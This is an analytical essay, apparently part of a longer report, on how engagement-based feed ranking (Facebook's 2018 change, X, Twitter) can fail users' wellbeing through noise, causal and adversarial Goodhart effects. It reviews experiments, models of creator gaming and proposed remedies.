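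Stone's objection is fair and applies to every deactivation study, because people know whether they have quit Facebook. It applies much less to the study by Braghieri and colleagues, since students who joined in 2004 had little reason to expect harm. Their estimate is about the same size as the 2020 estimate, which suggests that expectations don't fully explain the effect.

A person who leaves Facebook gives up friends' messages along with everything else, so these experiments don't measure the value of a comment. They are relevant to retention and time spent. If people feel slightly better after a month away, a company can't assume that more frequent visits are good for them, even if its most frequent users are also its happiest.

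### People who got a different feed

When Facebook publicly defended the 2018 change, it cited research on friends and family but not its own comparison of users with and without the new ranking. According to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users of the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months.

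Other internal tests also found little effect. In one, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Effects on whether News Feed showed users the people who were important to them were at best barely significant. This is odd, because the change was meant to show people more of their friends and family, and it suggests that the treatment was weak. If users hardly noticed a difference in who appeared, a change in their general wellbeing would have been surprising.

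The survey may also have missed a benefit from receiving comments. Burke and Kraut found that wellbeing improved when people *received* personal messages. A user's feed affects the comments she writes, but the comments she receives depend on her friends' feeds. If Facebook held back 1% of users at random, about 99% of their friends had the new ranking. Users in the holdout would have received nearly all the extra comments that everyone else received, so the comparison would have cancelled out the benefit Facebook was hoping for.

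Academics working with Meta tried stronger changes during the 2020 election. They gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshares for others, and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* summarises the effects on polarisation and other political attitudes as "robust null effects". Even removing reshares, which had been a large part of the problem with Facebook's metric, didn't change people's opinions. The published outcomes are mainly political, so these experiments don't settle anything about wellbeing.

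The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured both. It used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election, and compared five new rankings with the platforms' own. Two moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of those two also moved down toxic posts. The other three added news, posts that surprise people about the other party, or political posts that both parties would probably value.

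| Outcome, all five rankings together | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| General wellbeing (five questions, such as how often people felt calm and relaxed) | No significant effect |
| Experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

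The fall in the experience index came mostly from two rankings, the one that added news and the one with surprising posts. Both put material from accounts people did not follow into their feeds, and the researchers suspect this material displaced posts people found meaningful.

This index contains the study's only question about connection, which asks whether people had a meaningful one. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) listed "meaningful connection" as a separate outcome in the plan registered before the new rankings started, although half the questions under it were about negative experiences. The published index also covers useful information and content that is bad for the world, so we can't tell from a fall in the index whether people felt less connected.

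### No effect, or one too small to see

At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants agreed that ranking changes rarely have a measurable effect on wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms do not affect wellbeing, and the size of the tests supports this warning. The table shows how large a true effect would have to be for each test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

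| Test | Answers | Detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 survey, if the two groups were equal | 100,000 | 0.018 |
| The same survey, if the holdout was a tenth of the sample | 100,000 | 0.03 |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, comparing final answers only | 3,739 | 0.10 |
| Hiding toxic posts | 664 | 0.14 |

The third figure is too pessimistic because the researchers also used each person's earlier answers, which makes a test more sensitive when answers are stable over time. This let them detect a shift of 0.027 in hostility. Moods vary more than party loyalties, so sensitivity probably improved less for wellbeing. The estimate of 0.15 for toxic posts is barely above what the experiment could reliably detect, so the true effect is probably smaller because of the winner's curse.

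A correlation of 0.10 between active use and wellbeing is at the top of the range that Godard and Holtzman call negligible. If all four premises are true and the correlation is that high and entirely causal, a ranking change has to raise people's interactions by 0.18 standard deviations to improve their wellbeing by 0.018. Facebook's change mostly slowed a decline in comments, so it may well have raised interactions by less than 0.18 standard deviations. In that case, even a survey of 100,000 people would probably have found no improvement in wellbeing.

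A benefit that small could still be worth having. If 10% of users fall below a threshold for low wellbeing, and wellbeing follows a bell curve, an improvement of 0.02 standard deviations reduces that share to about 9.65%. Among two billion users, that means 7 million fewer people below the threshold. The average may also hide larger effects in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% could come from a 10% change for a tenth of users.

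So the 2018 survey makes a large average benefit from a user's own feed unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one, or a benefit from the comments people received. The burden of proof should still be on those who defend the metric, because Facebook asked publishers and users to give up other content in exchange for better wellbeing, and the one direct test we know of found no improvement.

### Testing the goal itself

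The surest remedy for causal effects is to randomise the change and measure the goal. A platform could prompt a random half of its users to comment on friends' posts, then ask both groups how close they feel to particular friends. Questions about a named friendship are more likely to show a change than questions about life in general. One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works". It had found it possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but quite hard to make people happier overall.

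To measure the benefit of receiving comments, the company would have to assign whole groups of friends to the same ranking, so that nearly everyone who might write to a user has the same ranking as she does. Assigning 100,000 people separately would give a more precise estimate than assigning a thousand groups of 100 friends, but it would not measure this benefit.

Outsiders can do some of this. In its call for entries, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* put the cost of testing one ranking at about $50,000, mostly to recruit and pay participants. But outsiders can't reorder feeds in other people's phone apps, and they can't easily enrol someone's whole circle of friends. A platform can do both, and it can survey its own users for almost nothing.

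Experiments also have to run long enough. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group. Users of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's feeds had up to six months to adjust, at least ten times as long as in most launch tests. Friendships probably change more slowly than viewing habits, so a test of closeness may need a year.

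Companies will not wait a year before every launch, so they need a *surrogate*, a quick measure that they have checked against the slow one. The check has to compare experiments rather than users. A company that has run 40 experiments can test whether the changes that raised friendly comments most also improved closeness or wellbeing most. The useless prompts in the model above would fail this test because they raised comments but left wellbeing unchanged.

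The check needs large experiments. If the true effects on wellbeing vary between experiments by 0.01 standard deviations, and each experiment has 5,000 answers per group, each estimated effect has a standard error of 0.02. Only a fifth of the variance in the estimates then comes from differences in the true effects, so even a perfect surrogate would correlate with the estimates at only about 0.45. With 50,000 answers per group, that correlation rises to about 0.85.

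A surrogate that passes the test is also valid only for changes like the ones tested. If all 40 experiments involved birthday reminders and friend suggestions, then most of the added comments would have been friendly, and the number of comments may have tracked closeness very well. But the same surrogate would give a high score to a ranking that added 2 friendly comments and 10 hostile ones.

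## Adversarial effects: creators who work to the metric

A company can check its metric against every change it makes to the feed and still miss the changes that other people make to their posts. Publishers, political parties, shops and spammers adapt their posts to whatever gets them shown. Comments may stop being a good sign of friendly conversation once people try to collect them.

### Campbell's law and the cobra effect

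Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial effects by the source of the other agents' motives. Under *Campbell's law*, agents exploit a selection rule they know to pursue their own goals. The social scientist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use an indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". In a *cobra effect*, the regulator's reward changes agents' goals so that they try to raise the metric.

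In the formal model of Campbell's law, the metric is M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is everything else the metric measures. Suppose the number of comments on a post depends on its value to readers (G) and on how much an unanswered question tempts them to reply (X). A T-shirt seller has 100 posts ready and wants people to see a link to his shop. If he adds the link to ten posts at random, a feed that sorts by comments will favour them no more than the rest. If he adds it to the ten posts with the most tempting questions, the feed will move his link to the top. The platform's selection then serves his goal, even though he hasn't raised the number of comments on any post.

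The cobra effect takes its name from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. The British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect, because the breeders acted on a cause of the metric that the authorities had overlooked. In a non-causal cobra effect, the reward leads agents to select more strongly for the metric, which worsens regressional or extremal effects. An example would be someone who reposts only last year's most-commented jokes to earn a share of the advertising money.

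Facebook has offered such rewards. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (2021) describes clickbait publishers who appeared in Myanmar and could earn thousands of dollars a month from Facebook, ten times the average salary. The money came from programmes such as Instant Articles, which hosts publishers' articles inside Facebook. At one point, as many as 60% of the web domains in Instant Articles used the writing tactics of clickbait farms. The Polish and Spanish parties that turned to attacks after 2018 fit Campbell's law better, since they wanted votes before Facebook changed anything.

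Neither effect requires malice. In early 2019, the most-shared story on Facebook was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be near Waco, Texas. Its headline included the words "In Our Area", and Nieman Lab thought many people had shared it because they took it for a story about their own town. The writer may just have been addressing local readers. Peretti's staff at BuzzFeed disliked the posts that the ranking rewarded, but felt pressure to make them anyway. A creator who tries ten styles and repeats the one that got the most comments will also end up making what the ranking rewards, without thinking about an algorithm.

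### When bait pays

Suppose a creator can put each unit of effort into either quality or bait. A unit spent on quality, such as checking facts or taking better photos, brings 1 comment and is worth +1 to readers. A unit spent on bait brings 3 comments and is worth −1 to readers. Each comment brings the creator reach worth p, and each unit of bait does k of damage to the creator's reputation. Quality therefore earns the creator p per unit and bait earns 3p − k, so creators switch to bait once 2p exceeds k.

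With k set at 1:

| Worth of a comment (p) | Quality earns | Bait earns | Total comments | Total value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | +10 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 30 | −10 |

The creator chooses quality in the first row and bait in the second. A platform can cause this switch itself if it decides that comments are meaningful and gives them more weight in the ranking, which can raise p from 0.4 to 0.6. Comments triple, so a team that judges the change by that metric will consider it a success.

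Creators differ in how much reputation they can lose. If k is spread evenly between 0 and 2 among 100 creators, the share who choose bait equals p. When p is 0.2, they produce 1,400 comments and a total value of +600. At 0.4 they produce 1,800 comments and +200, and at 0.6 they produce 2,200 comments and −200. Comments rise and value falls gradually as the weight increases, so there is no sudden jump to alert anyone.

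### Gaming and improvement

Creators can also raise a metric by making better things. A local newspaper that starts answering its readers' questions will probably get more comments, and its readers will be better informed. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) compares a student who studies for a test with one who cheats. Both raise their scores, but tests are meant to encourage studying, so a teacher would be wrong to treat every rise as gaming.

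Their model shows when a score can encourage the right kind of effort. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and an evaluator sees only the resulting measurements. If some mix of other actions can match the measurements from good effort with less effort, then no score that rewards higher measurements will induce any good effort. Without the harm to reputation, the creator above is in this position. A third of a unit of bait brings as many comments as a whole unit of quality, so rewarding comments alone will not induce any effort on quality.

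Adding a second measurement can make quality earn more than bait. Suppose a unit of effort spent on quality brings 2 comments and 2 bookmarks, while a unit spent on one kind of bait brings 3 comments and a unit spent on another brings 3 bookmarks. (Kleinberg and Raghavan use these numbers for studying, cheating on a test and copying homework.) Each kind of bait beats quality on one measurement, but matching quality on both takes two thirds of a unit of each kind, or 1⅓ units in total. If comments and bookmarks count equally, quality earns 4 points per unit of effort and bait earns 3.

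Adding a second measurement helps only if the two are weighted fairly evenly. If a comment counts more than twice as much as a bookmark, comment bait is again the best strategy. Facebook's 2018 points system, for example, counted a significant comment as 30 likes. A second measurement is also useless if a single trick raises both measurements.

In an earlier model, every response counts as gaming. In Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues' *Strategic Classification* (2015), a "jury" publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "contestant" can spend money or effort to change his features before the jury sees them. For instance, children from homes with many books do better at school, but if a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

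The jury can respond by raising the pass mark. Suppose everyone with a true score of at least 50 is qualified, and anyone will fake up to 10 points to get in. A pass mark of 60 then admits exactly the right people. But *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that those between 50 and 60 now have to make an extra effort, although they were already qualified. A creator in that range who refuses to use tricks would lose her place. Hardt and colleagues tried their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

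*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models agents who choose between manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, and improvement, which takes more effort but is certain to work. Those close to the pass mark manipulate. Some of those further away improve if the effort required is low enough, but if it is too high, agents either manipulate or do nothing. A payment programme that requires a minimum number of views has a fixed pass mark, though a feed does not.

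### Clickbait and quality in the same post

A creator can also put both kinds of effort into one post, such as a careful investigation under a lurid headline. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study this case. Two or more creators each make one post and choose its quality and its level of tricks. Users dislike tricks and won't look at a post that is worse for them than doing something else. From the posts a user would accept, the platform recommends the one with the highest engagement. In the simplest version:

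engagement = quality + tricks

benefit to the user = quality − tricks/t + α

cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of a post that took no effort, and γ is the cost of tricks, which is always below 1.

If t = 1, α = 1 and tricks are free, a post with quality 0 can have 1 unit of tricks before the user leaves, and a post with quality 1 can have 2. Competing creators use as many tricks as the user will accept, so the user gets a benefit of 0 from either post. If the platform picked posts at random, creators would put no effort into quality or tricks, and the user would get a benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that whenever users are all alike and α is positive, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than random recommendations. When users have different tolerances, they find examples where ranking by engagement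 is worse for users than random recommendations and others where it is better.

Immorlica and colleagues also prove that making tricks more expensive can lower the quality of what people see. Suppose a creator spends 1 unit in total. If tricks are free, all of it goes into quality, and the post has quality 1 and tricks 2. If each unit of tricks costs 0.5 (γ = 0.5), the same money buys quality ⅓ and tricks 1⅓. The researchers therefore argue that platforms should publish their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them.

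This looks like the opposite of the effort example, where making bait harder to produce pushes creators towards quality. The results differ because, in their model, tricks always remain the easier way to gain engagement, and users demand some quality in return. A small penalty therefore only uses up effort. The theorem doesn't cover penalties large enough to make tricks not worthwhile, and it assumes that all users are alike.

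Another result is that ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement if users differ enough in their tolerance for tricks. This is because, under engagement ranking, each creator aims at one type of user, expects a small audience and invests little in quality. When users are all alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

The model predicts that better posts will contain more tricks, because users put up with tricks when a post is good. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users judged tweets from their own feeds. They used likes to measure quality and found that tweets whose authors seemed angrier had more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, because likes are themselves a form of engagement, and anger may attract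 them whatever the tweet's quality.

### Facebook's rule against engagement bait

Facebook expected creators to chase comments. In December 2017, about three weeks before it announced the new feed, it began demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into interacting. *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) gives the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" According to *Facebook demotes spammy posts begging for likes and comments* (SiliconANGLE, 2017), the company sorted these posts by whether they ask for votes, reactions, comments, shares or tags.

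Facebook's teams categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model that detects bait. After a few weeks' notice, pages that repeatedly used bait faced a stricter penalty. Facebook exempted requests for help, advice or recommendations, such as an appeal to find a missing child. The company was trying to separate gaming of the metric from the conversations it wanted.

The rule first covered only English. Facebook extended it to Spanish, Arabic and several other languages by April 2018, and to Polish in June. It began applying the rule to bait in comments that November and to bait in the audio of videos in January 2019. Creators may have moved their requests to places the model didn't check, though Silverman and Huang don't say so.

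They also don't give the share of bait the model caught, which matters a lot. An anonymous page has almost no reputation to lose, so k is close to zero. If the platform hides a share d of bait posts, bait earns 3p × (1 − d) per unit and quality earns p. Such a page therefore does better with quality only if the platform catches more than two thirds of bait posts.

In 2021, Facebook's most-viewed posts in the United States were text memes that invited people to answer light questions, such as which foods they dislike. Engadget reported that the top one was a year-old picture that challenged users to find three words in a jumble of letters. These posts don't explicitly beg for comments, and a question about food is hard to distinguish from a request for recommendations. They probably waste space in the feed more than they harm readers.

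### Copied posts

Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, reported internally in 2019 on pages aimed at particular groups of Americans. Operators in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular pages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they mainly reposted content that already had high engagement. Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021), a blog that reposted part of MIT Technology Review's account of the report, says that such operators ran all 15 of the top pages for Christian Americans and 10 of the top 15 for Black Americans. Most wanted money and had no political aim. They posted whatever got engagement, which over time led them to post more misinformation and divisive political content.

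The title of Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) gives the size of the audience. MIT Technology Review wrote "nearly half a million Americans" in its later article. This may be a slip for nearly half of all Americans, which would fit the larger figure. Copying suits this business because someone else has already tested the posts. The operator picks those with the most engagement and doesn't need to understand the audience.

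Allen, a former Facebook employee, co-founded the Integrity Institute, which checks Facebook's quarterly lists of its most-viewed posts and links. In *The Integrity Institute's Analysis of Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report*, Allen (2022) applied four checks to each item. An item failed a check if a typical user could not find a named person behind it, or if the account broke Facebook's rules, spread its posts through a network of near-identical pages, or did not make its own material. The share of top items that failed at least one check rose from 65% to 85% during 2021.

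Creators weren't responsible for all of this rise. Facebook had been boosting posts from bodies such as UNICEF, which pass the checks, and these posts disappeared from the lists. It had also started adding Instagram Reels, many from anonymous accounts. The checks concern where a post came from, so a copied recipe fails even if the recipe is good. The lists are also short, and Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* warns that the top content accounts for only a small portion of all views.

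Still, some of it was plainly gaming. In early 2022, six of the top 20 links came from one spam site that Facebook later banned, according to Engadget's *It's still really easy to game Facebook's algorithm* (2022). *Widely Viewed Content Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Stepanov and Agranovich, 2022) reports that Facebook removed five of the listed items for inauthentic behaviour and a top post for breaching intellectual property rules. Allen's *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3* found that a link on the next list used "cloaking", in which the site showed a minimal article without ads to everyone except visitors who came directly from Facebook.

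The lists are a metric too, and Allen warns that Facebook could clean up the top 20 while leaving the problems lower down. He would prefer a weekly random sample of 10,000 views of public posts, which would be much harder to clean up.

### AI images, outrage and payments

Image generators have made engagement bait cheaper to produce. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein (2024) studied more than a hundred Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Spammers or scammers ran many of the pages, apparently for profit or attention. Typical images showed impossible wooden carvings or elderly people with birthday cakes, with captions written to attract congratulations, and many commenters seemed to think the images were real. One post with an AI-generated image had 40 million views and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023.

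In the effort example, a tool that doubles the yield of bait to 6 comments per unit lowers the switching point from p = k/2 to p = k/5. Creators who had avoided bait to protect their reputation may then start using it, even though the platform hasn't changed its weights.

Meta began labelling more AI-generated images in 2024. In 2025 it announced that accounts which repeatedly reuse other people's material would lose reach and payments. It also said it had removed about 10 million profiles in the first half of that year for impersonating large creators. A label shows readers how an image was made but doesn't change the reward for comments. Reducing reach and payments lowers p for the accounts Meta catches.

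Ordinary users also respond to rewards. William Brady and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. People who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later, and two experiments with 240 participants supported the idea that users learn to express outrage from feedback. Users also adjusted to their network's norms, and those in more extreme networks responded less to feedback. Since posts with moral-emotional words tend to get more shares, users often receive feedback that rewards outrage.

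Elon Musk, the owner of X, has described its goal as maximising "unregretted user-seconds". In January 2025 he complained that negative posts were increasing the time people spent on X but not the time they were glad to have spent. The goal is sensible, but time spent doesn't show whether users regret it. None of the fifteen actions in X's 2026 formula is a survey answer, so regret has to be inferred from actions such as blocking or muting someone. A user who regrets wasting an hour on a quarrel can therefore appear satisfied if they don't take one of those actions.

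X also pays creators, which adds a cobra effect to any effects of its ranking. When the programme began in 2023, creators received a share of revenue from ads shown among the replies to their posts, so a post that made people angry enough to reply could earn money. In late 2024 X began basing payments on engagement from its paying subscribers instead. This made fake free accounts less useful but gave subscribers a reason to trade replies with each other. X had ruled in 2023 that posts corrected by Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections, would earn nothing. That rule penalises some falsehoods but not insults, which contain nothing to correct.

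### Remedies and how to game them

Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan both doubt that keeping the weights secret works for long, because outsiders can learn a rule by watching its decisions. Suppose bait reaches three times as many people as ordinary posts on average, and the reach of single posts varies so widely that its standard deviation equals its average. After 100 posts of each kind, a publisher knows each average to within about 10% and can easily see the difference. If the platform changes its weights every month, a page that posts 20 times a day can repeat this test in ten days. Someone who posts twice a week can't finish it before the weights change, so secrecy mostly benefits professional publishers.

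A platform can also make the decision partly random. With a strict pass mark, faking 10 points can turn certain rejection into certain acceptance. If the chance of acceptance instead rises evenly from 0 to 100% over 50 points, the same 10 points add only 20 percentage points, and fewer people will find them worth faking. The drawback is that the platform rejects some good posts and accepts some bad ones. Large operators can also make up for bad luck by posting more often.

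Random surveys are harder to manipulate than comment counts, since nobody can volunteer for them. If a million people see a post and 0.1% comment, a spammer with 1,000 fake accounts can double the comments, but those accounts would be only about 0.1% of the people a random survey reaches. If 2% of real users answer and every fake account does, though, the fakes supply about 5% of the answers. Creators can also ask their fans to give top marks if a survey appears. And because platforms mostly rank by predicted survey answers, a spammer can instead fake the likes and comments that the prediction model uses.

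Platforms can also favour posts that appeal to different kinds of people. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2020 Facebook study in which comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher in quality and more respectful. Community Notes uses a similar signal to choose which corrections to show. If a feed ranks posts by the smaller of their like counts from two political camps, a post with 1,000 likes from one side and 20 from the other scores 20, and a post with 300 from each scores 300. To raise the first post's score to 300, its author needs likes from 280 more accounts that pass as members of the other camp, which takes time to arrange. Asking which foods people dislike is a much easier way to get likes from both camps. This remedy would work against a party's attacks on its opponents, but not against the puzzles and food questions that topped Facebook's list in 2021.

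Penalties on whole pages give creators more reputation to lose, unless they can start again under another name. If a new page takes 1 unit of effort to create and lasts for 50 posts before the platform catches it, the penalty is only 0.02 units per post. Platforms can make new pages less valuable by giving more reach to established ones. Allen proposes PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine. It scores a site by how many well-linked sites link to it. He extended the method to social media accounts and applied it to everything on Facebook's lists. Of the posts and links with scores up to 2, 87% failed his checks, and of those with scores of 3 or more, 93% passed. However, new creators with few links would have a harder time. And if links to a Facebook page determined its reach, spammers who already run networks of pages could link those pages to one another.

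## How to tell which effect caused a failure

If comments go up and users are no better off, any of the four effects could be the cause, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, collecting more survey answers won't stop a party from attacking its opponents, and penalizing spammers won't make birthday greetings bring friends closer. A platform can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as which posts people see or how easily they can comment.

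### Showing posts at random

To test how well predicted comments reflect what people think of a post, a platform can set aside a small share of views for randomly chosen posts, ask viewers to rate them, and plot the average rating against the prediction. Ratings from ordinary views can be misleading because, if the feed hides bad posts with few comments, the remaining posts with few comments will be better on average. This can make comments look like a sign of a bad post.

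If noise is the only problem, the plot shows a straight line that rises slowly. With a correlation of 0.2, posts predicted to be 1 standard deviation above average get ratings 0.2 standard deviations above average, and those predicted to be 3 above get ratings 0.6 above. An extremal effect bends the line, so the top posts get lower ratings than they would if the line stayed straight.

Extreme posts are rare, so a bend in the curve is hard to see. Among 10,000 rated posts, 100 are in the top 1%. The straight line predicts an average of 0.53 for them, with a standard error of about 0.1, so the platform would notice if the true average were zero. Only 10 posts are in the top 0.1%, and the standard error of their average is about 0.32, nearly half the predicted value of 0.67. To measure extreme posts more precisely, the platform can choose the same number of posts to rate from each band of predictions,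 at random within the band. The curve stays accurate because posts with the same prediction still have the same chance of being chosen.

A bend in the curve can have causes other than an extremal effect. Heavy-tailed noise can also pull down the ratings of the top posts, but if the noise is independent of quality, they fall only as far as the average for all posts. Creators can also cause a bend if everyone who makes bait aims for as many comments as possible, because the bait then collects at the top of the scale and lowers the average rating there. To check for this, the platform can draw a separate curve for posts that private individuals write for their friends, since these people have little to gain from reach. If that curve also bends, bait is probably not the whole explanation.

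### Raising comments without changing the posts

Such a plot can fail to show a causal effect, so the platform also has to raise comments for a random group and measure wellbeing. In the earlier model of closeness, if adding 2 points of comments raises wellbeing by 1, comments affect wellbeing as much as the ordinary relationship between them suggests. If wellbeing doesn't change, something else caused that relationship.

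Both groups should see the same posts. Changing the ranking alters what people read as well as how much they comment, so either could cause a bad result. A cleaner experiment would keep the order of posts the same and, for example, show half the users an open comment box under their friends' posts.

Facebook came close to this before it launched MSI, when it gave some posts a few more likes or comments and measured how much their authors posted afterwards. If it had also asked the authors how close they felt to their friends, it would have tested whether the extra feedback brought people closer.

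A null result is weak evidence unless the sample is very large. If an experiment raises interaction by 0.05 standard deviations, and the correlation of 0.10 between interaction and wellbeing is entirely causal, the platform needs about 630,000 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

### Scoring old posts with the new formula

To find out whether creators have adapted, a platform needs posts from before and after creators learned the rule. It should sample from everything they published, because the ranking also affects which posts people see. It can then score both sets with both formulas. The invented figures below show the share of hostile posts among the highest-scoring tenth.

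| | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from before the change | 10% | 16% |
| Posts from after the change | 14% | 30% |

The new formula adds 6 percentage points even with the old posts, because it picks more of the hostile posts that already existed. The newer posts add 4 points under the old formula, perhaps because of an election. The remaining 10 points of the 20-point rise appear only when the platform scores new posts with the new formula. They are the clearest sign of an adversarial effect, because creators have changed their posts in the direction the new formula rewards.

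### What each effect looks like

| Effect | What happens to the goal as the proxy rises | When it appears | Where on the scale | Remedy that should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Rises by less than the proxy | At once | Everywhere, in proportion | More or better measurements |
| Extremal | Rises, then levels off or falls | As soon as selection is strict enough | At the top | A cap, or new ratings of top posts |
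| Causal | Stays the same or falls | At once, or as users learn | Anywhere | Acting on what really produces the benefit |
| Adversarial | Falls even if the formula stays the same | After creators learn the rule | Wherever extra reach pays | Signals that are hard to fake, or penalties |

A successful remedy is some evidence of what caused a failure, but the same remedy often fits several causes. In 2022 Facebook found that people rarely gave negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, but that these clicks could still be used to predict which posts users would dislike. According to Cunningham and colleagues, adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. A second signal reduces noise, so the change may have corrected a regressional effect. But if people close angry viral posts most often,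 the prediction also works like a cap at the top of the scale.

Timing can also be misleading, because a slow decline may mean that creators are learning the rule or that users are gradually tiring of what they see.

### The same tweets in a different order

The best public test with a fixed supply of posts comes from Twitter. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order and could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 sets of answers.

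| Ranked tweets compared with the latest tweets | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

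The last difference is small in absolute terms. On a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), answers about political tweets averaged 0.52 for the chronological list and 0.47 for the ranked one, so people still wanted most of the political tweets the ranking picked.

All of these tweets existed at the same moment, so authors can't have changed what they wrote between one list and the other. Choosing differently among the tweets was enough to give people angrier ones. Independent noise can't fully explain the result for political tweets either, because it would leave the selected tweets no worse than the rest. For political tweets, higher predicted engagement probably goes with lower value, at least near the top of the scale. This would be an extremal effect only if it were limited to the top, and two lists are too few to show whether it is.

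A fixed supply doesn't rule out earlier adaptation. Twitter had ranked tweets by predicted engagement since 2016, so some users may already have learned to write angry tweets, which would then appear in both lists. Milli and colleagues note that the long-run effect on content may therefore be larger than the one they measured.

The lists differed in other ways. In the chronological list, 69% of the tweets came from accounts the participants followed, compared with 57% in the ranked list. Elon Musk wrote about 8% of the ranked tweets and less than 1% of the chronological ones. The news site Platformer had reported that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, part of the difference between the lists did not come from ranking by predicted engagement.

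In an exploratory analysis, the researchers ranked about 20 tweets for each person by whether the person wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply, and people did not get more tweets from their own side. A platform has thousands of posts to choose from, so a test with 20 tweets is weak evidence of how well this would work at full scale.

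*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of unfamiliar authors by looking only at posts from accounts people followed. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. People's rankings of these values had an average correlation of 0.30 with how often the accounts they followed expressed them. The correlation with how strongly X promoted posts expressing them was −0.15. The available posts matched people's values fairly well, so the mismatch arose when X chose which of them to promote.

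Replies may account for some of it. The values in posts that people liked or reposted resembled their own (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), while for replies the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to object, and a system that treats replies as approval will show them more posts they object to. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this mechanism, and their data on individual behaviour include only 961 actions by 149 people. X could test it by lowering the weight of replies for a random group of users.

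Changing which posts people see can also help, even if everyone keeps writing the same things. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month study with weekly surveys that compared three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one chronological, and one that moved down toxic posts and posts from people who post unusually often. The third feed cut exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform.

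### Slow changes that creators did not cause

In two company experiments mentioned earlier, the long-run effect was the opposite of the early one. Switching off some quality terms in Facebook's feed raised activity at first but had lowered it after two years. The largest early effects came from switching off the terms for clickbait and for pages stuffed with ads. Demoting tabloid-style videos on YouTube reduced watch time at first but had raised it by three months. Cunningham and colleagues take the long-run results from books about the companies and don't say how large they were.

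These reversals probably happened because people clicked on more headlines at first and later lost interest in a feed that kept disappointing them. The slow pace might also suggest that creators were adapting, but a holdout group chooses from the same supply of posts as everyone else. If publishers make less clickbait because the company demotes it for 99% of users, the other 1% will also have less clickbait available. Comparing the two groups therefore cancels out much of what creators do, so a gap that changes over time probably reflects a change in users' behavior.

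For a company whose goal is retention, clickbait produces a causal Goodhart effect. Clicks and return visits usually go together, but adding clicks through clickbait makes people less likely to return. If clickbait raises activity by 0.4% at once and disappointment then lowers it by 0.05 percentage points a month, a one-month test would show a gain of 0.35%. The gain would be gone after eight months, and after two years activity would be 0.8% below where it started.

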